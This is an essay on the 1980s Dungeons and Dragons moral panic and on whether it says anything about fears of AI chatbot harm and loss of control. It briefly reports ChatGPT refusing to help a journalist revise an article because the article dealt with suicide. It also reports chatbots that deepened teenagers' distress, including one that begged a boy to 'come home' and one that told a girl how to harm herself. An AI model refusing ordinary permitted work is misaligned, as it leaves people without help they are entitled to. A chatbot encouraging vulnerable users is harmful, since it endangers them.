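# The 1980s panic over Dungeons and Dragons and its use in arguments about AI risk

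## How the panic over Dungeons and Dragons rose and faded

Dungeons and Dragons is a role-playing game that Gary Gygax and Dave Arneson, two American wargamers, released in 1974. In the 1980s, campaigners in the United States blamed it for suicides, murders and devil worship among young people, and for some years police officers, school boards and television producers took their claims seriously. No court accepted those claims. The campaign had mostly ended by the mid-1990s, and sociologists now treat it as a standard example of a moral panic. Some commentators also cite the panic when people warn about artificial intelligence.

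A few people play the game around a table. One of them, the dungeon master, describes an imaginary place and whatever lives in it. The others each speak for an invented character, perhaps a thief or a wizard, and say what that character tries to do. Dice and tables of rules determine whether it works. Players only describe the action, but the first scare depended on the belief that they acted it out. The books could also look alarming to an outsider. The religion scholar Joseph Laycock, who wrote a history of the panic, told Geier, of the History Channel's website, that some covers had big red demons on them and that the rules inside made no sense to parents, many of whom settled on "better safe than sorry".

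A moral panic is a wave of public alarm out of proportion to the evidence of harm, usually directed at a group, a pastime or a technology. The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Cohen described a sequence in which the media present a group as a threat in simplified form, clergy, editors and politicians take a stand against it, experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the trouble then fades or changes shape. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for a moral panic: concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, a fair amount of agreement that the threat is real, disproportion between the worry and the danger, and volatility, meaning that the alarm rises and fades quickly. Disproportion matters most, because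 even very vocal public concern is not a panic if it roughly matches a real danger.

### The missing student

James Dallas Egbert III, a sixteen-year-old computer science student at Michigan State University, disappeared on 15 August 1979. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Disappearances & Dragons* (2019), he was under pressure over his grades, may have been using drugs, was struggling with his sexual identity, and had left a suicide note. His parents hired William Dear, a private investigator from Texas. In Egbert's room, Dear found a board with pins in it and thought they formed the shape of the campus power plant, which was part of a network of steam tunnels. Students told him they sometimes explored the tunnels. Egbert also reportedly played Dungeons and Dragons, so Dear guessed that he had gone into the tunnels to act out the game and had got lost or hurt.

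DM David recounts in *The Media Furor* that the university at first refused to let Dear search the tunnels, so he went to the press to pressure it into agreeing. Within a week, according to the game historian Jon Peterson, the story had reached "virtually every major American media outlet". The New York Times wrote of a "bizarre intellectual game", a phrase that DM David quotes along with several like it in *D&D's Biggest Controversies Ranked*. A San Francisco paper ran a headline about a "fantasy cult angle". The eventual search found the tunnels empty.

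The guess had been poor from the start. Cardwell (1994), in *The Attacks on Role-Playing Games*, argued that Dear had mixed up three unrelated things: the folklore about steam tunnels found at nearly every American college, a tabletop game, and a medieval re-enactment society whose members dress up and carry mock swords. Neither Dear's team nor the campus police found any game materials in Egbert's room, or anyone on campus who had played with him, though he subscribed to the game's magazine and had registered for at least one convention. Cardwell was not neutral, since he belonged to a group that defended role-playing games, but he took these details largely from Dear's own book.

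Egbert telephoned on 13 September and gave his location in Louisiana. Dear then told a press conference that the disappearance had nothing to do with the game, though he still called the game unhealthy. The correction did little to end the speculation about the game. Egbert took his own life in August 1980, and CBS repeated the speculation when it reported his death.

Fiction helped entrench the press version of the Egbert case. Rona Jaffe's novel *Mazes and Monsters* (1981) borrowed from it, and in December 1982 CBS broadcast a film of the novel, with Tom Hanks as a student who can no longer tell the game from reality. Some campaigners treated the novel as fact. In a 1985 press release, the psychiatrist Thomas Radecki called it an "investigative book" and quoted a letter from its fictional college newspaper as if a real person had written it.

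### Patricia Pulling and BADD

Irving "Bink" Pulling, a Virginia high school student, died by suicide on 9 June 1982. He had played Dungeons and Dragons at school, in a programme for gifted pupils. His mother, Patricia Pulling, came to believe that a curse in the game had caused his death, and the family's lawyers told the courts that a teacher who was playing had put it on him. Classmates who had been there denied that this had happened. Others told the Washington Post that he had trouble fitting in and other problems unrelated to the game.

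The family first sued the school's principal for $1 million. According to Stackpole's *The Pulling Report* (1990), the court dismissed the case on 26 October 1983. In June 1984 the family sued again for $10 million, naming two teachers, the game's inventor and its publisher, TSR. Education Week's *News Updates* (1984) reported that the same judge dismissed this suit because it stated no valid claim under Virginia law. Such a dismissal means that the alleged facts would not entitle anyone to damages even if they were true. The first case didn't reach the evidence either, because the dispute was over whether a public official could be sued at all. The courts therefore never ruled on whether the game had harmed Irving Pulling.

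Pulling continued her campaign outside the courts through a group she named Bothered About Dungeons and Dragons, or BADD. Sources disagree about when it began. Some accounts give 1982, the year her son died. Wilson (2019), in an undergraduate thesis, gives 1983, and Waldron (2005), in *Role-Playing Games and the Christian Right*, places it after a dismissal that he dates to 1984. The dates most likely differ because the group grew gradually out of Pulling's own letters and telephone calls.

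### How the alarm spread

BADD was small and depended on allies. The most important was Radecki, who ran the National Coalition on Television Violence from Illinois. Laycock's *Dangerous Games* (2015) describes a coalition drawn from the Christian Right, psychology and law enforcement, and each group had its own ways of reaching the public. Pulling co-wrote a pamphlet, *Dungeons & Dragons: Witchcraft, Suicide, Violence*, which Czerwonka dates to about 1985. The evangelist Jack Chick drew a comic tract, *Dark Dungeons*, for churches and schools to hand out. Pat Robertson, whose Christian Broadcasting Network reached millions of homes, told viewers that young people were "going totally crazy" because of the game, according to DM David.

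Waldron distinguishes three phases in the accusations against the game. Critics first claimed that it taught children to put hexes on teachers and parents, then, from the mid-1980s, that it drove them to suicide and violent crime, and finally, around 1990, that it recruited them into Satanism. Cardwell suggests that the first shift happened because magic is hard to prove, whereas suicides are a matter of public record. By the last phase, the alarm over the game had merged into the satanic panic, the wider American scare of the 1980s and early 1990s about secret cults that supposedly abused and killed children.

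In January 1985, BADD and Radecki's coalition asked the Federal Trade Commission to require warning labels on the game. The commission passed the petition to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which found the connection between the game and the danger too weak to justify a label. The petition relied on nine cases. By Cardwell's count, one had no name, date or place, one was an accident, three involved children of BADD members, and in three more the parents said the game had nothing to do with the death.

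The CBS programme *60 Minutes* still gave the game a segment on 15 September 1985, in which Radecki linked it to 28 murders and suicides. Pulling said that suicide notes, police reports and coroners' reports confirmed the link. In an exchange that the documentary producer Retro Report later used in its film on the panic, the correspondent Ed Bradley asked Gygax whether he would question twelve murders and suicides with one connecting factor. Gygax replied that he would, but scientifically, and that this was "nothing but a witch hunt". Gygax had an interest in the outcome, but his argument was the stronger one. Pulling herself put the number of American players at four million, and among that many young people some would die in any year whether or not they played.

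The police were a less visible but perhaps more important audience. Pulling and other speakers taught seminars on "cult crime" at 100 to 300 dollars a person. BADD also gave officers a profile of the teenager at risk from Satanism, who was between 11 and 17, intelligent, creative or curious, and either an over-achiever or an under-achiever. It advised officers to keep an open mind, but also to expect anyone involved in satanic activity to "deny a great deal". Stackpole pointed out that this advice made a truthful suspect look like a lying one. An accompanying questionnaire made the problem worse by supplying model answers, many of them wrong for any game other than Dungeons and Dragons. It also included a question about the *Necronomicon*, a book of forbidden lore that the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft made up for his stories.

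Pulling also offered herself to the courts as an expert. Her first case was the trial of Darren Molitor, who had killed a young woman, Mary Towey, in Missouri. In her book *The Devil's Web* (1989), Pulling wrote that after several days of objections the judge let her explain the game to the jury. But Molitor told Stackpole that she and Radecki had testified with the jury out of the room, because the judge had ruled the matter irrelevant. Sean Sellers, a triple murderer whom Pulling often cited, wrote to Stackpole that the game had contributed to his Satanism much as an interest in electronics can contribute to building a bomb. He said that using him as a typical case was "either irrational or fanatical".

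Pulling's best-known statistic rested on an arithmetic error. In January 1988 she told a Richmond magazine that, at a conservative estimate, about 8 percent of people in the Richmond area were involved in satanic worship at some level. The Richmond News Leader calculated that this would be roughly 56,000 people, more than the number of United Methodists there. Pulling told its reporter that she had estimated 4 percent of teenagers and 4 percent of adults, and added the two. But if 4 percent of each group are Satanists, so are 4 percent of the two groups combined. When the reporter pointed this out, she answered that it didn't matter because 8 percent was probably conservative anyway, and she widened "satanic worship" to include New Age pursuits such as channelling. Even 4 percent would have meant some 28,000 people in the Richmond area alone, at a time when another Richmond paper was citing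 an official estimate of a little over 30,000 for the whole country.

It is harder to say how many people believed these claims. Cardwell sorted 111 wire-service stories from 1979 to 1992 by whether most of their relevant paragraphs were for or against the games, and counted 80 against, 3 in favour and the rest neutral or mixed. He did the sorting himself, and a less committed reader might have classified some stories differently, though hardly enough to balance the totals. Schools were more divided than the newspapers. Hooper (1985), in *Controversial Game Retains Its Backers*, reported that districts in a handful of states had barred the game, while some gifted programmes still used it. In Putnam, Connecticut, a Christian group petitioned the school board for a ban after a thirteen-year-old player died by suicide, and the board refused twice. The boy's mother wrote to the local papers that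 no game was to blame, and that people were using a tragedy for their own purposes. The episode meets Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criterion of agreement less well than their other four.

### Why it faded

The campaign against the game weakened partly because it failed in court. Waldron found no civil or criminal case in which blaming the game had worked, and each loss gave defence lawyers less reason to try the argument and deprived BADD of a platform. Researchers who studied players did not find the harm that campaigners claimed. Later claims that the games were a form of devil worship and a cover for human sacrifice put off many people who had been willing to listen to concerns about suicide. The game's popularity probably hurt the campaign too. By 1990 several million people were playing at least once a month, and many of the suburban parents BADD hoped to persuade knew a player or two and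 could see that the charges did not fit them.

In *The Pulling Report*, the game designer Michael Stackpole compared newspaper articles with the copies that Pulling handed out to police and the public. Waldron says that the game manufacturers' trade association commissioned the report, so readers had reason to be wary, but its case is strong because it rests on documents that anyone could check. Pulling's copy of the Washington Post's story on her son stopped after 14 of its 20 column inches, leaving out a classmate who said that the boy had problems unconnected with the game. In a story about an Arizona teenager's death, she had rearranged the last page so that it ended on a police chief's remark blaming role-playing games rather than on the mother's wish for answers. The reporter who had written the story confirmed the change when Stackpole showed him the copy.

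Stackpole also compared Pulling's accounts of her son. On national television she said his death had taken the family by surprise. Two years earlier, she had told a seminar of detectives about weeks of obvious torment, and her own lawyer had argued in court that the school knew the boy was severely distressed. One can read this less harshly than Stackpole did, since bereaved parents often go back and forth over what they knew, but the inconsistencies still weakened BADD's founding case. Her credentials were also thin. A radio station introduced her in 1987 as a private investigator with six years' experience, but Virginia had licensed her only that October, after a course of at most 48 hours.

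Radecki lost credibility in the same years. He claimed to be on the medical faculty of the University of Illinois, but Cardwell found that he had only ever held an honorary clinical title, which the university withdrew in 1985. Radecki left his coalition in 1992. In 1988, two players had founded a committee to answer the accusations, and it gave reporters and officials the players' side.

Waldron read through gaming magazines and players' forums and found that letters and articles about attacks on the hobby peaked between 1988 and 1992. After that he found almost nothing apart from a few retrospectives. This suggests when players stopped feeling under attack, but it doesn't show that the press in general dropped the subject in 1992, as people sometimes claim when they cite him. The subject stayed on television a little longer. *Cruel Doubt*, a drama that tied a North Carolina murder to the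 game, first aired in May 1992, and a network showed it again in August 1993. Still, the panic was fading, and parents were finding newer things to worry about, first video games and later phones and social media. Pulling died of cancer in 1997, at 49, and BADD did not continue after her death.

### What it cost

Most of the harm to players was petty, but some was serious. Waldron's correspondents described bans, seized property, and teachers and counsellors who checked them for signs of suicidal or violent behaviour. Some also described expulsions and beatings. Shops closed and a few small publishers went out of business. These are the recollections of people who cared enough to write in, and Waldron says the extent of the trouble is difficult to judge. Cardwell looked into one case first-hand. In 1984 a junior high school teacher denounced four pupils as Satanists in front of the school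 because they had been playing before lessons began. One of the four came from a strict fundamentalist family. Another's parents worked in law enforcement, and their investigation confirmed the pupils' account. The teacher apologised, the school kept its ban on playing before class, and the teacher received a merit raise at the end of the year.

TSR made some concessions to its critics in 1989, when it removed the words "demon" and "devil" from the second edition of the advanced rules and gave the creatures invented names, tanar'ri and baatezu. The old words gradually returned in the late 1990s under a new owner, and few people objected.

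The panic is unlikely to have hurt TSR's sales. Revenue rose from 2.3 million dollars in 1979 to 8.7 million by the end of 1980. People who tell the story often credit the scare, but sales had been doubling every year before Egbert disappeared, so that trend alone would explain a rise to about 4.6 million. Cardwell also notes that TSR signed a distribution agreement with Random House at around the same time. Still, sales of the beginners' set went from perhaps 5,000 copies a month just before the disappearance to over 30,000 by the end of 1979, and weeks of front-page coverage very likely contributed to so sudden a jump. BADD did not exist in 1979, so this jump is little evidence of its effect on sales. The main evidence for the later years is the word of TSR's spokesman, who told Hooper after the *60 Minutes* broadcast that the phones were ringing constantly and that not one call was negative.

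The satanic panic did far more harm than the campaign against the game. The two shared speakers and audiences. Officers who picked up Pulling's questionnaire at seminars also heard supposed survivors of satanic cults tell their stories there, and some of those officers went back to work on cases involving children. The McMartin preschool case in California was built on interviews in which adults had led small children towards the answers they wanted. It ended in 1990 without a conviction, after seven years of investigation and trials. Dan and Fran Keller, who ran a day-care centre in Texas, spent 21 years in prison before their release in 2013, and the district attorney's office did not declare them innocent until 2017.

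## The case that fears about AI repeat the pattern

People who call the alarm about AI a moral panic are usually answering one of two fears. The first, chatbot harm, is that conversations with AI chatbots contribute to users' suicides, delusions or dependence. The second, loss of control, is that advanced AI systems could act against human wishes and people could no longer stop or correct them. The comparison with Dungeons and Dragons fits the first fear much better than the second.

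The lawsuit discussed in *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic*, a 2025 article in the online technology magazine Freethink, closely resembles one from the Dungeons and Dragons panic. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother sued Character.AI, the company behind it. Patricia Pulling was also a grieving parent who sued over a teenager's death and blamed a product built on role-playing.

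Warnings about loss of control are mostly about what more capable AI systems might do to everyone, so campaigners cannot point to a particular child, as campaigners against Dungeons and Dragons did. Some of the people giving the warnings also build the technology, whereas the makers of Dungeons and Dragons denied that their game was dangerous. The remaining similarities are more general: dramatic predictions, eager press coverage and a long record of earlier predictions that failed.

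### From the game to AI by way of an archive

Dungeons and Dragons often enters arguments about AI indirectly, through Pessimists Archive, a collection of old scares run by the writer and technologist Louis Anslow. Freethink's *Louis Anslow* page says the project aims to "jog our collective memories" about the hysteria that often greets new technologies and trends. Anslow reproduces old newspaper articles with the most breathless passages highlighted in yellow. A guest essayist for the Daily Maverick, a South African news site, found them amusing in hindsight. The scares involve the Walkman, pagers, coffee, bicycles and factory-made ice, among other things.

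A round-up from Pessimists Archive includes Dungeons and Dragons under the heading "FUD&D (1985)", a pun on "fear, uncertainty and doubt". The item is a few lines long and doesn't mention AI. It describes controversy over violent and sexual content, quotes Thomas Radecki calling the game "essentially a worship of violence", and includes a joke that before video games it was board games. It leaves out the suicides that made the scare frightening. The neighbouring items cover a 1924 ban on crosswords in University of Michigan classrooms, a woman who wanted age limits for Pac-Man, and an attempt to keep pagers out of Illinois schools. Beside these, the campaign against the game looks sillier than it did to parents who believed that children were dying.

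The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought the collection into the AI debate in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, and that Pessimists Archive makes the pattern "vividly clear". To show that even AI had caused a panic before, he linked to an article that Anslow had published three days earlier about the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Anslow called the original AI doomer. The passage does not mention Dungeons and Dragons, so the link between the game and AI here is that the collection covers both.

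Andreessen also conceded that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, so a moral panic doesn't show that there is "nothing to be concerned about". People who repeat the argument sometimes leave this out. He objected that panic inflates a concern that may be legitimate until serious problems become harder to deal with.

Andreessen had a financial interest in the outcome, because AI is core to many of the start-ups he invests in, as Guzman (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. Yet much of his essay is about other people's interests. He borrowed a distinction from the history of Prohibition between "Baptists", who sincerely wanted alcohol banned, and "bootleggers", who made money from the ban. In his account, the Baptists of AI are sincere believers in catastrophe, and the bootleggers are company heads who want rules that would keep out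 smaller competitors. He added that researchers and activists who are paid to warn about AI are probably bootleggers too. By the same reasoning, readers should discount an AI investor's arguments against regulating it. Andreessen accepted that attacking motives is not enough, and went on to argue against the fears themselves.

### The argument step by step

The full argument, put together from several writers, is that new pastimes and technologies regularly cause alarm, and many of them turn out to be harmless. Rare tragedies, unfamiliarity, and people who gain from the alarm help sustain it, and it fades once most people have first-hand experience of the new thing. On this view, widespread alarm about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

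The history of Dungeons and Dragons supports each of these premises. BADD compiled a list of deaths, parents doubted the charges once they knew a player, and Pulling taught seminars for a fee. Present-day writers see similar incentives in news about AI. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, for example, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who pointed out that sensational stories about technology take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers.

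An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that nine in ten harmful technologies set off a panic, and so do nine in ten harmless ones. Then news of a panic should not change anyone's estimate of the harm. Other evidence, such as a medical study, a chat log or a laboratory test, still has to be judged separately from the history of panics. In this careful form, the argument is a reason to ignore the alarm and look at the evidence, which is compatible with Andreessen's concession.

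The best scholarly support comes from *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben. The paper begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on film and radio. Preston thought many of them consumed these dramas much as an alcoholic drinks. Orben found that people now compare phones and social media to drugs in much the same way, while many parents would be delighted to see their children listening to radio plays.

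Orben describes a four-stage cycle. First, people become worried about a new technology, usually for children's sake. Politicians then take up the issue, which gives them good headlines and sometimes draws attention away from harder problems, and they ask scientists for a solution. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with the same crude question of whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Before they have a useful answer, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead. Orben named the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever.

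Orben's research on digital technology has also found small effects. Future, an online magazine, reported that technology use shifted young people's well-being by less than half a percent, about as much as eating potatoes. This is a good reason to doubt sweeping claims about a ruined generation, but because the figure is an average, it is a weaker reason to doubt that a product has badly hurt a few people.

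Orben's article supports the argument less than people who cite it may suppose. It does not discuss AI, and its examples are mostly media that children use at home, so it is far more relevant to chatbots than to loss of control. Orben also does not say that every past worry was baseless. She argues that a panic usually ends because a newer technology attracts attention, and rarely because anyone has settled the question. If so, the end of a panic is poor evidence that the danger was imaginary. She also warns that the past is often too different from the future to predict what a new technology will do, and that seriously harmful technologies, if they do not exist yet, are "just a matter of time". She advises governments to act before the research is complete and to correct their policies as results come in.

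### Chatbots as the new Dungeons and Dragons

The Italian journalist Alberto Puliafito (2025) makes the most direct comparison in *Un'ondata di panico sull'intelligenza artificiale* ("A wave of panic about artificial intelligence"), an article for the magazine *Internazionale*. He retells the stories of Egbert, Pulling and Radecki, then turns to Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. They had printed hundreds of pages of his conversations with ChatGPT and believed he would still be alive without it.

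Puliafito argues that blaming the game spared parents, schools and perhaps society as a whole from asking how they had failed an unhappy teenager, and that AI is now an equally fashionable and convenient target. He says he doesn't know whether the parents in the Raine case will win or whether OpenAI could have done more, but he doubts that bans will help. He mentions that ChatGPT refused to help him revise the article because it dealt with suicide. He would gladly accept such a restriction if it were sure to save a life, but he suspects its real purpose is to protect the company from lawsuits.

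Puliafito makes the parallel look stronger than it is by writing that the courts rejected Pulling's claims for lack of evidence. Neither suit got as far as a ruling on the evidence, so her defeats don't show how a court would judge hundreds of pages of chat logs.

An essay in The Philosophical Salon places the Dungeons and Dragons panic in a much longer series of fears, from Plato's worries about writing to later ones about the printing press, heavy metal, violent video games and chatbots. It draws on the media scholar Kirsten Drotner, who used the term "media panic" for the habit of blaming a new medium for problems that already existed. On this view, Setzer's attachment to the chatbot was a symptom of his isolation. The essay also cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who found that people with full social lives can benefit from such programs, while lonely people are more likely to develop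 unhealthy attachments to them. But the essay describes chatbots as amplifiers of distress, and amplifying a person's distress helps cause what happens next, even if the chatbot did not start it. The essayist partly accepts this, saying that the illusion of intimacy is a product of design which people should monitor and improve.

The 2025 Freethink article makes a similar case without mentioning Dungeons and Dragons. Its writer compares the Setzer suit to earlier, mostly unsuccessful lawsuits that blamed songs, a video game and a Netflix series for suicides. The writer also points out that news reports often quoted one line as if the chatbot had urged Setzer on, when in the same message it told him not to even consider it. This correction is useful, and the selective quotation recalls how Pulling trimmed newspaper articles. The writer is less persuasive about a later exchange, in which the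 chatbot begged Setzer to "come home". The software may well have treated this as part of a fantasy, as the article suggests, but that has little bearing on whether a company should offer such a character to a fourteen-year-old.

To avoid another panic, the same writer proposes deciding in advance what findings would show that chatbots harm young people, then running studies with decent samples and clinically validated measures, and looking for effects large enough to matter. The writer concedes that chatbots may cause real problems for some young users, and that failing to alert anyone to Setzer's state could amount to negligence.

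Others object that the coverage leaves out the benefits. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* cites a study in which one in eight young people had used chatbots for mental health support, and over 90 percent of those users said the conversations were helpful. Chatbots could still cause rare and serious harm to others, but a fair account has to include the people they help. BADD never took account of the players who enjoyed the game.

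Defenders of the comparison also see its limits. *The Satanic Panic Found a Chat Window* (2026), a personal essay, recalls when people thought heavy metal killed teenagers and Dungeons and Dragons summoned demons, and objects to a new panic about people who fall in love with chatbots. But it accepts that "AI talks back". A chatbot can adapt to a lonely user in real time, and its maker may profit when the user stays longer. The essay calls for age limits, plans for handling a crisis, and holding companies accountable for how they design their products.

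### Loss of control as the next failed prophecy

Writers who dismiss the risk of losing control of AI tend to cite precedents other than Dungeons and Dragons. McKenzie's guest post for Pessimists Archive, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), compared Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famine. The world's population then more than doubled, but farming became far more productive and the predicted famines did not come. McKenzie argues that fear of overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

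Ehrlich's forecast is a better match for fears about AI than the Dungeons and Dragons panic is, because he too predicted a catastrophe for the whole world. It also illustrates the strongest practical point on this side, that false alarms can do great harm when governments act on them. McKenzie's technical objections have held up less well. One was that nobody was close to building such a system, which was much easier to argue in March 2023 than at the end of 2026.

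Anslow gave his own view in The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), where he called people who warn of extinction "secular doomsday preachers". He criticized a statistic that the campaigner Tristan Harris had used in talks and in a newspaper article, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. The figure came from a single survey question answered by about 150 people, some 3 percent of the 4,271 experts contacted. The statistic was weak and his criticism was fair, much like Stackpole's and Cardwell's criticisms of BADD. Anslow does not mention Dungeons and Dragons in this article either.

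Andreessen rejected the fear for two main reasons. He wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and that it cannot want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. He also complained that believers in the danger offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. The second objection is better, because a program doesn't have to be alive to do things its owners never wanted, but people who predict a disaster should be able to say what signs would come before it.

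Warnings from AI companies are a problem for this argument, because it is hard to call a fear ignorant when the people who build the technology share it. The usual answer is that the companies gain from fear. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* says "The paranoia is the marketing", since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Some executives may well think this way, but a motive to exaggerate does not show that a warning is false.

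In *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), the conservative columnist Josh Hammer makes the same charge against the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI had the potential to "destroy humanity", and calls this a sea change in less than a year. But the earlier poll he compares it with was about support for data centres, so the comparison doesn't show how much fear of extinction has grown. His parallels are the Salem witch trials and the COVID-19 lockdowns. The second is an odd choice, because COVID-19 killed millions of people, whatever one thinks of the lockdowns. Hammer accepts that some worries about AI are valid, and his first example is a chatbot that tells a troubled teenage girl how to harm herself.

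## The case that a past false alarm says little about a new risk

The failed campaign against Dungeons and Dragons shows that many people can fear something harmless. Critics of the comparison with AI accept this but deny that it makes AI any safer. Their objection is mostly about logic, so it applies both to harm from chatbots and to loss of control over AI.

Interviewers made a similar comparison when they asked the computer scientist Cal Newport whether worries about smartphones were a passing moral panic. Newport wrote the argument out as a syllogism: some technologies that once worried people turned out to be harmless, smartphones are a new technology that worries people, and therefore smartphones will turn out to be harmless. The conclusion would follow only if every technology that once worried people had turned out to be harmless, and his counterexamples include nuclear weapons and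 unregulated industrial food.

### The "coffeepocalypse" argument

In 2024 a blogger who takes AI risk seriously gave the AI version of this reasoning a mocking name, the "coffeepocalypse" argument, after an online thread about rulers who once feared coffee. The blogger's essay discusses coffee and mentions violent video games but not Dungeons and Dragons, so applying its reasoning to the game is new.

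Taken literally, the argument is that people feared the game and the game was harmless, so AI is harmless. The blogger compares this to arguing that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. A single false alarm can disprove the claim that alarms are never false, but hardly anyone believes that claim.

A more charitable reading is that people mention the game as a reminder of many other scares that came to nothing. But people have also often worried too little, as they did about tobacco and leaded petrol until both had done enormous harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, long before governments did much about either. Anyone who dismisses new alarms because past ones were false would have to show that false alarms outnumber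 real ones, and few people try. Some real alarms also look false afterwards because people acted on them. The hole in the ozone layer is no longer frightening, largely because governments banned the chemicals that caused it.

How someone found the example also matters. A person who searches old newspapers for false alarms will find some whether they made up a tenth of all alarms or nine tenths, so finding another is almost no evidence of how common they were. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when cases are chosen for the feature they are meant to demonstrate. If an alarm picked at random proved false, that would be slight evidence that false alarms are common. But people remember the campaign against Dungeons and Dragons largely because it was so wrong, and Pessimists Archive, which Andreessen cited, collects such scares on purpose.

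Collections of scares also leave out the technologies that caused none. Currier quotes a 2026 New York Times article by Andrew Heisel, who reviewed more than 40,000 newspaper articles and found no evidence of panic about the telephone. His review included every headline about the telephone in one database from the invention's first 30 years. The telephone is therefore a counterexample to Andreessen's claim that every important technology set off a panic. Public alarm may be some evidence of risk, though one counterexample can't show how much.

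The blogger admits that people who warn about AI sometimes argue in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who gives such warnings, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of nuclear power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The blogger had liked this as a warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible, but then noticed that a hostile reader could restate it in the same form as the coffee argument. In that form, it says that people wrongly ruled out nuclear reactions, so they may be wrong to rule out superintelligent AI too. But experts have also called perpetual motion machines impossible, and were right to do so.

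### How much one more false alarm should count

Suppose someone remembers ten past alarms, three of which were about real dangers, and knows nothing else about a new alarm. A reasonable first estimate is a 30 percent chance that the new alarm is about a real danger. Then this person learns about the false alarm over Dungeons and Dragons. Now 3 of the 11 past alarms were about real dangers, and the estimate falls to about 27 percent.

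Direct evidence about the new case, perhaps from a medical study or a laboratory test, might then give a result that is ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by ten. Without the game as evidence, odds of 3 to 7 become 30 to 7, or about 81 percent. With it, odds of 3 to 8 become 30 to 8, or about 79 percent. The direct evidence moves the estimate by about 50 percentage points, while the game moves it by about two. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would lower the estimate to about 4 percent in either case.

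Even the first small drop, from 30 to 27 percent, assumes that the game was picked at random from past alarms. If it came from a list of false alarms only, it would have been on that list no matter how many other alarms were real, so the estimate should stay at 30 percent.

### Counts of real and false alarms

Someone making a fair count of past alarms would have to choose them before knowing how they turned out. Mazur came fairly close in a book that judged old warnings with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. According to a review, Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had already collected for a 1977 book. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

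On that record, an alarm had a 58 percent chance of being real, and adding Dungeons and Dragons would lower the figure to 56 percent. The choice between this record and the invented one, which starts at 30 percent, affects the estimate far more than adding the game does. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, where the reference class is the set of past cases to which a new case is compared.

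The same book looked for early signs that distinguished true alarms from false ones. Alarms were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or an advocacy group. They were also more often true when they appeared in isolation than when the news was already full of other threats. The amount of hype made no difference. Both signs counted against the alarm over Dungeons and Dragons, which was led by advocacy groups and merged into the wider satanic panic. But the signs are fallible. Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and citizen, when people were already worried about other chemicals, and she was right about the damage to wildlife.

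In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and checked each one against scientific reviews. They counted an alarm as false only if it had led a government to regulate and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

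| Verdict on the 88 cases | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

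The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* was the source, at least in part, of 28 of the 88 cases. Its title limits the list to false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner judged six of the 28 to be real risks, including asbestos in schools, and only two to be false alarms. People who collect false alarms evidently include some real risks by mistake.

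The 4 false alarms among the 88 cases don't show how often alarms are false, because the cases are not a sample of all alarms and the definition of a false alarm is narrow. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism is a clear false alarm, but it doesn't count because no government stopped the vaccinations. Dungeons and Dragons probably wouldn't count for the same reason, since the federal agencies declined to require a warning label. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false would raise the total to 15, still well below the 28 real risks. That total would be too high, because one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Some of the other verdicts are debatable too. For example, the 28 real risks include the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, which most food regulators consider safe.

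The chapter concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed ones. This conclusion is less secure than the verdicts on individual cases, because the missed alarms were also a selected list. The agency's first volume of case studies consisted entirely of them. Both counts also mostly cover chemicals, medicines, diseases and machines, and scares about games, music or comic books may well be false much more often. The figures are therefore a better guide to a new drug than to a new pastime, and people disagree about which a chatbot resembles.

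### What the label "moral panic" leaves open

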